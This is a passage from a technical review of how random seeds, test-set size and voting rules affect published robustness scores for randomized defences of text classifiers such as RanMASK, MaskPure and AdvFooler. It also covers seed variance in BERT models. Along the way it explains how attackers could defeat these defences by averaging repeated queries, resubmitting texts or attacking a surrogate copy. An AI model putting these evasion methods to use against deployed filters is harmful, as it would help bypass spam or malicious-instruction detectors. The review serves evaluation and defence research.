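where B(α; u, v) is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters u and v. They set α to 0.05. With 4,500 correct copies out of 5,000 the bound is 89.3%, and with 90 out of 100 it is 84%. Even 11 correct copies out of 11 only show that p is at least 76%. For the 43-word item, 11 unanimous copies would certify three changed words, and 5,000 unanimous copies would certify six (own calculation).

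### What the 95% confidence covers

The confidence level applies to the sampling of masks for one text and one trained model. For each text, there is a chance of up to 5% that the sampled masks were unusually favourable and the bound is too high. The confidence level doesn't account for the choice of test texts or for retraining, which would change p_c(x) for every text and might change which texts are certified.

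The certificate applies to the vote over all possible masks, but a working system uses far fewer. If p_c(x′) is 0.52, the full vote is correct, while a vote over 101 copies is correct 66% of the time (own calculation). A certified text can therefore get different labels in different runs.

The estimate of β may also be too low. Zeng and colleagues justify setting it to p_c(x) by choosing the changed positions at random, but an attacker would choose the most informative words, and copies in which those words are visible are probably easier to classify than average. With β = 1, which is always safe, the five-word example requires p_c(x) above 0.90 instead of 0.84 (own calculation).

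The published certificates also seem to be one word too large. At 40% masking, a single changed word stays visible in about 60% of copies, so with RanMASK's choice of β, p_c(x) − βΔ is at most about 0.4. This is below the threshold of 0.5, yet RanMASK's table lists a median certificate of one word at that rate. The printed procedure increases d until the test fails and then returns the value that failed, which would explain the error. MaskPure's table also lists one word at 10% masking, which is impossible for the same reason. If this explanation is right, RanMASK's best result on AG News is a median of four words rather than the published five (own calculation).

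A comparison in *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) lists RanMASK as certified against substitutions only. Inserting or deleting a word shifts the position of every later word, so RanMASK's proof no longer applies. Text-CRS adds certificates for insertion, deletion and reordering.

Zeng and colleagues did repeat one experiment. Their plot of robust accuracy against masking rate shows averages over five runs with different random initialisations. Their certificate tables give one value for each masking rate, so readers can't see how much the median certificate would change with retraining.

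### Clean accuracy as an accidental repeat measurement

Clean accuracy does not depend on the attack, so when a table lists it separately for each attack, using the same classifier and texts, the columns are repeated measurements of one quantity.

Gietz and Kalita tested MaskPure on AG News with a fixed set of 1,000 texts and report clean accuracy for each of three attack settings. The undefended BERT classifier, which is deterministic, has 95.9% accuracy in all three. MaskPure with averaged scores has 96.3%, 95.6% and 95.9%. These differences probably come from the random choice of masked words, since neither the classifier nor the texts seem to have changed.

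The other two voting rules always choose the same winner from the same votes, so their six clean scores can be treated as measurements of one rule.

| Rule on AG News | Clean accuracy in each measurement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores | 96.3, 95.6, 95.9 | 0.35 |
| Label with the most votes | 95.9, 95.6, 96.0, 95.7, 95.6, 95.8 | 0.16 |

Together, the nine values give a prediction-time standard deviation of about 0.23 points, well below the binomial standard error of 0.6. The same noise would result if 22 of the 1,000 texts each had a 50% chance of being classified correctly and the predictions for the rest never changed (own calculation). This fits the vote arithmetic, in which a few borderline texts cause most of the fluctuation. The estimate applies only to unaltered texts, and robust accuracy probably fluctuates more.

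The RanMASK results on IMDb allow a similar check, because Zeng and colleagues list clean accuracy beside each of three attacks. Four of the five deterministic models have the same value each time, and the fifth changes by half a point. RanMASK's clean accuracy ranges from 93.0% to 93.5% with averaging and from 92.5% to 93.5% with majority voting. All accuracies in that table are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that they come from 200 texts, although the paper states 1,000 per dataset. Half a point would then be one text (own calculation).

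On AG News, however, even the undefended RoBERTa model's clean accuracy varies, with values of 93.9%, 94.7% and 94.2%. A deterministic model would get the same accuracy every time on a fixed set of texts, so Zeng and colleagues probably drew a new sample for each attack. If so, the RanMASK scores reported alongside these contain noise from both masking and text sampling.

### A half-point lead on 100 texts

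On IMDb, Gietz and Kalita compare MaskPure with Li, Song and Qiu's method under a TextFooler attack limited to 12 synonyms per word. MaskPure's best robust accuracy is 82.0%, against 81.5% for the older method. Because film reviews are long and slow to attack, they tested MaskPure on only 100 texts, so the lead of 0.5 percentage points is equivalent to half a text.

The binomial standard error is 3.8 points for MaskPure and 1.2 points for the older method, which Li, Song and Qiu tested on 1,000 texts. The standard error of the difference is

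√(3.84² + 1.23²) ≈ 4.0 points

and the 95% interval for MaskPure's lead runs from about −7 to +8 points (own calculation). The result is consistent with a substantial advantage for either method. Even with separate samples of 25,000 texts each, the size of IMDb's test set, half a point would fall within the margin of error. Testing both methods on the same texts would probably narrow the interval.

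The older method scores 81.5% on 1,000 texts. In a separate experiment on 100 texts, Li, Song and Qiu report 86.0% for what appears to be the same configuration under the same attack. That 4.5-point difference is nine times MaskPure's lead, and text sampling alone could explain it.

Text sampling can't explain the differences between the undefended models. Under TextFooler with 12 synonyms, plain BERT has 20.4% robust accuracy in the main results of Li, Song and Qiu, 10.0% in their smaller experiment and 5.3% in Gietz and Kalita's MaskPure paper. Either the attack was effectively stronger in Gietz and Kalita's set-up or their classifier was weaker. They copied the 81.5% from Li, Song and Qiu instead of rerunning the method, so that score and MaskPure's come from different conditions. If the attack was stronger, the copied score makes MaskPure's advantage look too small.

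The 100-text experiment can still detect large effects. Li, Song and Qiu found a robust accuracy of 86% with ten refilled copies and 63% with one. Even if the two scores came from separate samples, the 23-point gap would be almost four standard errors (own calculation). Using more than ten copies did not help. They suggest that a smoother average gives the attacker a clearer signal, so making a defence less noisy does not necessarily make it more robust.

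### Larger leads on 1,000 texts

MaskPure's leads on AG News are much larger, and both sides of the comparison were tested on 1,000 texts. DeepWordBug, in the table below, alters characters instead of replacing words. SAFER is an older certified defence that votes over copies of a text with randomly chosen synonyms, and it assumes the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. All scores are robust accuracies in per cent.

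| Attack on AG News | MaskPure | Best rival in MaskPure's table | Best rival in the earlier papers | Lead over the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 87.8 | 78.4 (SAFER) | 80.3 (RanMASK) | 7.5 |
| TextFooler, 50 synonyms | 84.0 | 68.6 (RanMASK) | 78.6 (SAFER) | 5.4 |
| TextFooler, 12 synonyms | 85.8 | 61.5 (Li, Song and Qiu) | 61.5 (Li, Song and Qiu) | 24.3 |

Gietz and Kalita describe MaskPure as more than 10 points ahead of the compared methods, apart from SAFER. But the RanMASK scores they copied come from a version with 5% masking, and Zeng and colleagues report higher scores for a variant that is more likely to mask words to which a language model assigns low probability. Zeng and colleagues also report SAFER's score under TextFooler, which the MaskPure table omits. Adding these results reduces two of MaskPure's three leads.

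Text sampling still does not explain the leads. The standard error of the difference is between 1.6 and 1.9 points, so the leads are between 3 and 13 standard errors (own calculation). The remaining explanations are differences in training, attack set-up and voting rule. The voting rule matters most for the largest gap, since MaskPure scores only 63.9% with averaging, the rule that Li, Song and Qiu use.

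Gietz and Kalita give one value per cell and mention no repeated runs, so we don't know how much retraining would change the scores. If each method's score varied across retrained models with a standard deviation of 2 points, similar to RSMI's spread on RoBERTa, the 5.4-point lead over SAFER would be only 1.6 standard errors and the 7.5-point lead over RanMASK would be 2.3. The 24.3-point lead would still be more than seven standard errors (own calculation). Retraining each method a few times could settle the two smaller comparisons.

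### DiffuseDef and RobustMask

DiffuseDef adds noise to the output of the last hidden layer instead of masking words. Its denoising layer then runs for five steps, and the classifier uses the average of ten denoised versions. Most of the network runs only once per text, so ten versions need 267 billion operations, compared with 459 billion for RanMASK with ten copies. Averaging again makes a large difference, raising robust accuracy on AG News under TextFooler from 64.2% with one version to 84.5% with ten.

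Li and colleagues average DiffuseDef's scores over five random seeds, but their main results don't include the spread or show whether the model was retrained for each seed. These omissions matter when scores are close. On AG News, DiffuseDef scores 84.5% when built on FreeLB++, a variant of FreeLB, and 82.7% when built on RSMI. With five runs each and equal spreads, this 1.8-point gap would be significant at the 5% level in a t-test only if the standard deviation across runs was below about 1.2 points (own calculation). RSMI's own standard deviations on film reviews were 0.84 and 2.10 points, so either outcome is plausible.

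*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies random masking to search engines, where an attacker edits a document to move it up the results. The method averages a document's relevance score over many masked copies. Ranking quality on unaltered documents changed little whether it used 50, 100 or 200 copies.

MaskPure also adapts the RanMASK certificate, but its printed bound multiplies βΔ by one divided by the number of possible masks. Δ already accounts for the number of masks, so the extra factor makes the bound too small. In a two-word text with one word masked, the printed bound allows the average score to rise by at most one quarter, but changing one word can raise it by one half (own calculation). The certified results therefore need checking against the code.

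The attack tests do not depend on this bound, but they use few queries. The dataset has 43 queries with relevance labels, and the percentages in the main attack results match counts out of 41 or 42. Under PRADA, a word-substitution attack, the success rate is 78.6% against the undefended BERT model, 38.1% with 30% masking and 33.3% with 60% masking, which correspond to 33, 16 and 14 successes out of 42. The binomial standard error of the 33.3% rate is 7.3 points (own calculation), so the benefit of masking is clear, but the two-query difference between the masking rates is too small to show which is better. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

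## When randomness misleads the attack instead of protecting the classifier

More runs reduce the uncertainty in a robustness score, but they cannot correct for an attack that searches badly. TextFooler follows changes in the classifier's confidence scores. If a defence makes those scores very noisy, or holds them constant until the label flips, TextFooler may miss altered texts that would fool the classifier. Because this happens with every seed, a lead over another defence can be stable without reflecting any gain in robustness.

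### Random masking with one copy and with fifty

Moon and colleagues found this problem when they compared random masking with RSMI's masking of influential words. They removed RSMI's noise layers and second vote, which left a deterministic model that masks the words with the largest gradients. The other model masks random words and averages its predictions over several masked copies. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

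| Words masked | Random, 1 copy | Random, 5 copies | Random, 10 copies | Random, 50 copies | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.65 | 97.95 | 99.68 | 100 | 96.55 |
| 2 | 76.57 | 90.84 | 93.11 | 96.27 | 83.12 |
| 3 | 70.05 | 86.34 | 90.08 | 92.76 | 90.81 |
| 4 | 65.34 | 78.86 | 79.74 | 82.64 | 81.34 |
| 5 | 68.35 | 86.31 | 90.70 | 96.26 | 80.72 |

With one masked word, the attack's success rate rises from 86.65% with one copy to 100% with fifty. Moon and colleagues conclude that random masking had mostly obfuscated the attack by hiding useful substitutes in noise, without making the classifier harder to fool.

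Which method looks better also depends on the number of copies. With one copy, random masking has the lower attack success rate in all five rows, by 7 to 21 points. With fifty copies, gradient-guided masking has the lower rate in all five, although two of those leads are below 2 points and could be chance. A team that tested only one copy would have preferred random masking, and the gaps are so large that no number of extra seeds would probably have changed that. Moon and colleagues give one value per cell and do not name the dataset or the attack for this experiment.

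Using more copies makes accidental wrong answers rarer but also gives the attack a clearer signal. The clearer signal mattered more here, whereas in Li, Song and Qiu's experiment ten refilled copies were much more robust than one.

### Three voting rules for MaskPure

A score that hardly changes can mislead an attack as much as a noisy one. Gietz and Kalita illustrate MaskPure's three voting rules with five copies of a text, whose scores for the first of two labels are 0.90, 0.76, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.16. The first rule returns the average, 0.726. The second returns the share of votes, 0.8, because the classifier assigns four of the five copies to the first label. The third returns 1 for the winning label and 0 for the other.

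Suppose a new substitute lowers the fourth copy's score from 0.81 to 0.60. The average falls to 0.684, so TextFooler can detect that the substitute helps. The vote share stays at 0.8 and the winner's score at 1. If the fourth copy's score falls further to 0.45, the vote share drops to 0.6, but the winner's score stays at 1.

| Rule | Smallest visible change with 11 copies | Robust accuracy on AG News |
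|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores | any size | 53.5% |
| Share of votes | one vote, or 0.09 | 69.3% |
| Winner only | none until the label flips | 84.0% |

These robust accuracies come from TextFooler with 50 synonyms per word, on 1,000 texts. Under the winner-only rule, a word's importance score is zero unless deleting that word flips the vote. TextFooler then has no basis for ranking most words, and it cannot combine several small gains into a successful attack.

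The vote-share and winner-only rules always choose the same label, so any altered text that fools one also fools the other. Yet their robust accuracies differ by 14.7 points, about eight standard errors (own calculation). The extra robustness must therefore come from withholding information from the attack. Gietz and Kalita acknowledge that such rules mislead greedy searches and call for attacks that can handle majority votes.

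Withholding scores has some practical value, since many deployed systems return only a label. However, MaskPure's components are publicly available models, so an attacker could build a copy that returns averaged scores, attack it, and submit the resulting texts to the real system. Gietz and Kalita did not test this attack, and robust accuracy against it could be much closer to 53.5% than to 84.0%.

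RSMI shows the same effect. When Moon and colleagues replaced averaged scores with a vote count, robust accuracy under TextFooler rose by 8.5 to 22.4 points across three datasets and two models. On IMDb with BERT, it rose from 56.4% to 77.2%. This gain is about 25 times RSMI's standard deviation of 0.84 points over three training runs (own calculation), so a reader could not have inferred it from RSMI's stability across seeds.

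### AdvFooler and the case for noise

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* argues for using randomness to hinder an attacker's search. Attackers who can only submit texts and read scores have to search, so making the search harder protects against them. The paper's method, AdvFooler, adds Gaussian noise to the hidden layers, as RSMI does, but needs no retraining or voting.

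A short derivation shows how the noise disturbs TextFooler's word ranking. Let f(x) be the score for the correct label and x̃ the text with one word deleted, so the word's importance is f(x) − f(x̃). Split the network into a first part h and a remainder g, and add noise with variance ν to the output of h. For small noise, each score shifts by the noise multiplied by the gradient of g. The measured importance then follows a normal distribution around its original value, with

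variance = ν · ( ‖∇g(h(x))‖² + ‖∇g(h(x̃))‖² )

The printed theorem omits the squares, but they follow from the approximation in its proof. Words with similar importance can now swap places in the ranking. In one news item, the word with the highest measured importance changed from "Airlines" to "Yesterday".

Too much noise also changes the labels of unaltered texts. In the paper's measurements on AG News, masking words (RanMASK) or swapping in synonyms (SAFER) makes the classifier's loss vary much more than AdvFooler's noise does. The loss rises as the correct label's probability falls. RanMASK and SAFER therefore need special training and a vote over many copies of each text to stay accurate, and both did much worse when the paper tested them without voting. AdvFooler's noise changes the loss less, so it can disturb the attack's word ranking while leaving most labels unchanged.

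On IMDb with BERT, AdvFooler raised robust accuracy under TextFooler from 11.9% to 49.1% and the attack's average number of queries from 439 to 2,759. Classifying the test set took 77 seconds with AdvFooler, 75 with the undefended model and 1,752 with RanMASK.

AdvFooler also helped against an attack that sees only the classifier's labels. This attack starts from a heavily altered text that already gets the wrong label and moves it back towards the original, stopping at the last version that still fools the classifier. A random wrong label can make it accept a version that the classifier usually labels correctly. The evaluation submitted each final text five times and used the most frequent label, so a single random error did not count as a successful attack. Robust accuracy rose from 58.3% to between 78.8% and 85.7%, depending on the noise level. An attacker could probably reduce this benefit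 by stopping earlier and accepting a few more changed words.

Two tables in the paper seem to report the same AdvFooler configuration on IMDb with RoBERTa, but their robust accuracies differ: 63.7% and 64.7% under TextFooler, 62.2% and 60.3% under a second attack, and 49.4% and 50.2% under a third. If these are repeated measurements, their standard deviation is about 0.9 points (own calculation). AdvFooler's 0.1-point lead over SAFER under TextFooler is far too small to count as evidence.

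The paper does not test an attacker who repeats each query and averages the answers, but it acknowledges that averaging would bring the importance scores close to their original values. This also follows from the derivation, in which the noise changes the variance of each importance score but not its mean.

### Averaging the attack's signal

The number of queries an attacker needs to average depends on the size of the noise. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 0.05, and deleting one word lowers the score by 0.02 more than deleting another. With one query per word, the attacker puts the two in the wrong order 39% of the time. Averaging 25 queries per word reduces this to 8%, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.2%. For a 43-word news item, 25 queries per deletion come to 1,075 queries, half the common limit of 50 queries per word (own calculation). Noise therefore offers substantial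 protection if each query costs money or risks detection, but much less if queries are free.

Researchers have studied averaging in more detail for image classifiers. An attacker with full access to an image classifier can calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows this gradient in many small steps. Against a stochastic classifier, the attacker can average the gradient over several random draws before each step, a technique called expectation over transformation.

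In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues reran attacks on five published stochastic defences without this averaging. The attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, compared with 100% in the original evaluations. They needed suitable step sizes and sometimes more steps, because a long series of small steps already averages over many draws. Explicit averaging helped when the noise was stronger. One test used heavy Gaussian noise on ImageNet, a large photo dataset. An attack aiming for a particular wrong label succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of ten draws each, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw.

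Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, explain why averaging helps but cannot cancel the randomness completely. An attacker calculates a change to the image using one set of random draws, and the classifier then judges the changed image using another. For a classifier with straight decision boundaries, the attack fails if

margin / (gradient length × cos α) > size of the change

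The margin is the correct label's lead over a competing label. α is the angle between the attacker's direction and the best direction for the new draws. If α is 90 degrees or more, the attack cannot reach that label. Using more draws in the attack makes α smaller on average, but never zero, because the classifier's draws still vary.

The number of draws used for the final prediction has little effect in this theory. More draws reduce the angle, which helps the attacker, but they also shorten the average gradient, which helps the defender, and on average the two effects cancel. Däubener and Fischer tested six networks with 1 and 100 prediction draws, always using 100 draws for the attack. Robust accuracy changed by less than one point in five of the networks and rose from 44.7% to 48.0% in the sixth. That rise is too large to attribute to chance, given standard deviations of 1.19 and 0.24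 points over ten estimates (own calculation).

Däubener and Fischer varied the prediction draws separately from the attack draws. In a query-based text attack, each answer combines all the copies, so a higher vote count also gives the attacker a better average. This difference could explain why their result seems to contradict the random-masking experiment, where the number of copies mattered a great deal.

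### Variance and usefulness

Stronger randomness can avoid this problem, but it also causes the classifier to make more errors on ordinary inputs. Developers usually reduce these errors by training on randomised inputs and voting over many copies. Gao and colleagues argue that these fixes also remove the protection, because a classifier that has learned to ignore the randomness behaves almost as if there were none.

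They prove this for a simple case in which each input is a single number. Inputs from the two classes follow normal distributions with means +1 and −1 and variance 1. The undefended classifier uses the sign of the input, and an attacker can shift the input by at most ε. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and variance σ². The table gives the results in per cent for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1 (own calculation from their formulas).

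| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 69.1 | 17.8 |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1 | 60.9 | 14.3 |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0 | 63.8 | 16.1 |
| Noise, retrained, many votes | 84.1 | 69.1 | 17.8 |

Adding noise lowers the attack success rate, but only because the classifier gets fewer inputs right before the attack. Robust accuracy also falls. Retraining and voting restore both clean and robust accuracy and remove the apparent gain. Gao and colleagues measure robustness only on inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, so their measure shows an improvement when noise is first added.

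Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One defence applied up to six random transformations to each image. After they trained the classifier on transformed images, its clean accuracy recovered to over 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

These results may not apply fully to text. RanMASK also trains its classifier on randomised inputs, but masking can remove an attacker's word completely, whereas the noise in the simple example leaves the attacker's shift in place. The attackers in these experiments also had full access to the network, and Gao and colleagues agree that randomness hinders an attacker who can make only a few queries.

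### Submitting the same text repeatedly

Randomness can also help an attacker who does no searching. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. If the classifier labels a text correctly with probability p, and the draws are independent, it labels the text correctly on all N submissions with probability pᴺ. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the text doesn't help the attacker.

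Three classifiers with the same average score can differ greatly under repetition. The standard deviations in the table are for a score measured by submitting each of 1,000 texts once (own calculation).

| Classifier | Correct after one submission | Standard deviation | Correct in all ten submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of texts always correct, the rest never | 80% | 0 points | 80% |
| 60% always correct, the rest half the time | 80% | 1.0 point | 60% |
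| Every text correct with probability 0.8 | 80% | 1.3 points | about 11% |

An attacker with ten tries per text would defeat the last classifier on nearly nine texts in ten. A paper could still report the classifier's robust accuracy as 80.0 ± 1.3% over several inference seeds, and readers would reasonably consider that result stable.

The standard deviation does contain some information about survival. For a fixed trained model and fixed texts, let pᵢ be the probability of a correct answer on text i. The average of pᵢ gives the score for one submission, and the average of pᵢ² gives the share of texts that survive two. The difference between them is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which also determines the variance of the score. If s is the standard deviation across runs, written as a fraction, and n is the number of texts, then

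loss from one submission to two = n · s²

On 1,000 clean texts, randomness at prediction time gave MaskPure's accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.23 percentage points. If each text were submitted twice and had to be classified correctly both times, accuracy would fall by only 0.5 points (own calculation). The drop would probably be larger on attacked texts.

Lucas and colleagues tested repeated submission against randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos, and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. They compared this with a deterministic version that uses the same noise for every prediction. When images were submitted repeatedly, the random version was less robust at every vote size tested, including the 100 copies that its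 developers had used.

The robustness certificate relies on fresh random draws, so it no longer holds if the noise is fixed and an attacker knows it in advance. Fixing the noise also doesn't stop an attacker from submitting slightly different versions of a text. Adding a word, for example, could change which words a fixed seed masks, so each version would give the attacker another chance to fool the classifier.

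### DiffPure with fixed noise

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness contributes to robustness when the attacker submits each image only once. DiffPure, a 2022 defence for image classifiers, adds random noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model. MaskPure applies a similar idea to text. DiffPure had 88% robust accuracy with fresh noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns, it matched the fully random version.

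Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the noise, because the fixed version keeps 67 of the 88 points. But the loss of 21 points fits poorly with their general claim that making a defence deterministic does not reduce its robustness. Their other two cases fit the claim better. With randomized smoothing, the random and fixed versions had the same robust accuracy when using about five or more noisy copies, and with a defence that uses an energy-based model, the two were nearly identical.

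The rise from 67% to 83% suggests that some of the extra robustness came from misleading the attack. Alternating between two patterns hides almost nothing from an attacker, who could average the gradient over both. The attack may instead have calculated each step using one pattern, only for the step to be applied to the other. Lucas and colleagues do not report an attack that averages over both patterns, which would test this explanation.

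A June 2026 survey found no published diffusion-based attack that was adaptive, meaning designed around the defence, for text purification defences. The published scores for these defences come from attacks such as TextFooler, which were designed for ordinary classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who knows how they work.

Making a defence deterministic also allows a brute-force check for errors that an attack misses. Lucas and colleagues tried this on an image defence that was already deterministic but made gradients hard to follow. One run of PGD found 63% of the vulnerable images that any of their methods found, and a grid search found 95%. On an undefended classifier, PGD found 92%. A similar check is possible for text if the attacker changes only one word. A 43-word news item with 50 synonyms per word has 2,150 possible single substitutions,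 so an evaluator could test all of them. Changing two words, however, gives about 2.3 million combinations (own calculation).

### Mean over runs or survival over repeated tries

How an evaluator counts repeated answers can matter more than the number of seeds. Suppose a classifier labels an altered text correctly with probability 0.8. If the evaluator submits the text five times and takes the most frequent label, as in AdvFooler's label-only test, the classifier passes 94% of the time. If a single wrong answer counts as a failure, it passes only 33% of the time (own calculation).

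The mean over runs suits systems that classify each text only once, such as a news sorter. It also suits comparisons between training methods, as long as the attack works equally well against both. Survival over repeated tries suits a spam filter or a detector of malicious instructions, where the sender can try again and needs only one success. The number of tries should reflect how many the real system would allow before blocking the sender.

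To estimate survival, an evaluator can submit each final altered text m times and count the correct answers, cᵢ. For N tries, with N no larger than m, an unbiased estimate for that text is

C(cᵢ, N) / C(m, N)

This is the share of all possible groups of N submissions in which every answer was correct. Averaging it over all texts gives the survival rate. Raising the observed share cᵢ/m to the power N overestimates a text's chance of surviving, on average. With 18 correct answers out of 20, for example, it gives a 35% chance of surviving ten tries, while the unbiased estimate is 24% (own calculation).

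## One hundred BERT models and ten verified networks: equal accuracy, unequal robustness

The RSMI experiments gave a first indication of how much robustness varies between training runs, but three runs are too few to show much about the distribution. More models were trained in two other experiments, one with 100 copies of BERT and the other with ten small image networks on each of two datasets. In both, models with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data differed widely on a harder test, though neither experiment attacked a text classifier.

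### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All copies started from the same pretrained BERT and made three passes through the same data. They differed only in the training seed, which determined the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples.

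On 9,815 MNLI pairs not used in training, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. All 100 models were right on 6,526 pairs, and all were wrong on 526. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a dataset that exposes shortcuts. A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut fails when subject and object swap places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." HANS also targets two narrower assumptions, that a sentence implies any run of consecutive words in it and that it implies any complete clause in it. Each shortcut gives the right answer for five types of sentence pair and the wrong answer for another five.

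Every model scored at least 93% in all three categories when the shortcuts gave the right answer. The table shows percentage accuracy when the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50%.

| HANS pairs on which the shortcut fails | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, all five types | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
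| – with a prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| – with a relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| – with a conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| – passive sentences | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Consecutive words, all five types | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Complete clauses, all five types | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Chance variation in the predictions for individual sentence pairs cannot explain the spread in word-overlap scores. The binomial standard error at a score of 28% would reach 12 points only if the test had about 14 pairs (own calculation), and HANS has far more. Some training seeds must have produced models that rely more on word order than others.

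A spread this wide can produce large gaps between identical methods. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 points, two runs of the same training procedure differ by 14 points on average. Three runs would typically span about 20 points (own calculation), while the 100 models spanned 50. A small spread does not guarantee good performance, since the models agreed closely on the passive sentences and nearly all of them failed.

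### Two groups of models

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many sets of weights that fit the MNLI data about equally well. The word-overlap shortcut rarely causes errors on the training data, so small random differences determine whether a model ends up relying on it. They propose training data that cover more kinds of sentence, or models with a stronger built-in preference for grammatical structure. They also cite an older experiment on an artificial task, in which 50 models all scored above 99% on ordinary test data but ranged from almost 0% to over 90% on a new kind of input.

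Later work supports this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the 100 models fall into two groups, which correspond to how well the models perform on the word-overlap part of HANS. Training error stays low along a path between the weights of two models in the same group, but not between models in different groups. One group makes some use of grammar, while the other treats a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words.

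If a method produces two kinds of model, its mean score may not be typical of either, and a few runs can miss one kind entirely. If one run in five produces the rarer kind, three runs would miss it 51% of the time and ten runs 11% of the time (own calculation). An experimenter who saw only the common kind would also report a standard deviation that is much too small.

### The pretraining seed

All 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT, and McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if the pretraining were repeated too. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made it possible to check this by pretraining 25 copies of BERT from scratch, each with different starting weights and data order, and then training each copy on MNLI five times.

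Models that shared a pretraining run gave the same label to 93.6% of MNLI pairs, compared with 90.1% for models from different pretraining runs. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, agreement was 88.3% for models that shared a pretraining run and 81.9% for those that didn't. Accuracy on those pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. McCoy and colleagues' 50-point range covers only the word-overlap pairs, whereas the 20-point range also includes the two categories in which nearly all of their models did badly.

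Most text defences start from a single released copy of BERT or RoBERTa. Retraining a defence from that copy shows how much its score varies around one starting point, but not whether it would keep its lead with another copy. Pretraining each model took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, so few teams would repeat it, but anyone can use the 25 models that Sellam and colleagues released.

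They also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which estimates the combined uncertainty from having only some of the possible seeds and test examples. It samples the seeds and the test examples separately, both with replacement, and recalculates the average score. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the average could have differed with other seeds and examples.

One experiment trained BERT on text with swapped pronouns to try to reduce gender bias. One set of 25 models used this text only in extra training at the end, and a second set used it throughout pretraining. The second set had a lower bias score, 0.192 against 0.256. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the test examples gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so the difference was inconclusive even though it had looked clear when only the seeds were resampled.

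### When differences in accuracy are test-set noise

A spread between training runs does not always mean that some models are better. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. With 64 passes through the training data, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

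Jordan used a split-half check to test whether the best networks really were better. He divided the test set in two and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so their success on the first half was almost entirely luck with particular images.

Jordan then estimated how much the networks' accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images. Let eᵢ be the share of training runs that misclassify image i, N the number of test images and s the standard deviation across runs. If errors on different images are independent, they contribute a variance of Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)/N². Subtracting this leaves the variation in true accuracy:

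variance of true accuracy ≈ s² − Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)/N²

For CIFAR-10, the measured standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would give 0.145. The remaining standard deviation is 0.033 points, so a larger test set would remove nearly all of the spread. Networks trained for only four passes through the training data had a standard deviation of 0.56 points. Independent errors alone would give 0.22, and the remaining standard deviation is 0.52.

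Fixing only one source of randomness, such as the starting weights or the order of the data, does little to make long training runs more alike. When Jordan changed a single weight by 0.1% early in a long training run, the network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images. Networks with completely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%.

The MNLI results broadly follow the same pattern. A range of 1.2 points over 100 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. Since two models disagree on 6.9% of pairs, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points, which would account for roughly 60% of the variance (own calculation). Any real differences in MNLI accuracy were therefore very small compared with those on HANS.

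For two-label problems, Jordan also derives a simpler estimate of the variance, the error rate divided by 2N. It assumes that the share of training runs choosing a label matches how often that label is correct, which implies that two networks disagree about as often as a single network errs. The BERT models erred on 16% of MNLI pairs but disagreed on only 6.9%, so the assumption may fail for models that share a pretrained starting point.

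Jordan found two exceptions to the general result, one of which is unstable training. Over 1,000 runs of the standard BERT on a small paraphrase dataset, the standard deviation was 0.80 points in measured accuracy but only 0.21 in true accuracy. For a larger version of BERT, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs produced models of very different quality.

True accuracy also varies more between networks when the test data differ from the training data. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photos, its standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photos and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. HANS is a more extreme case because sentences like those it contains rarely appear in MNLI.

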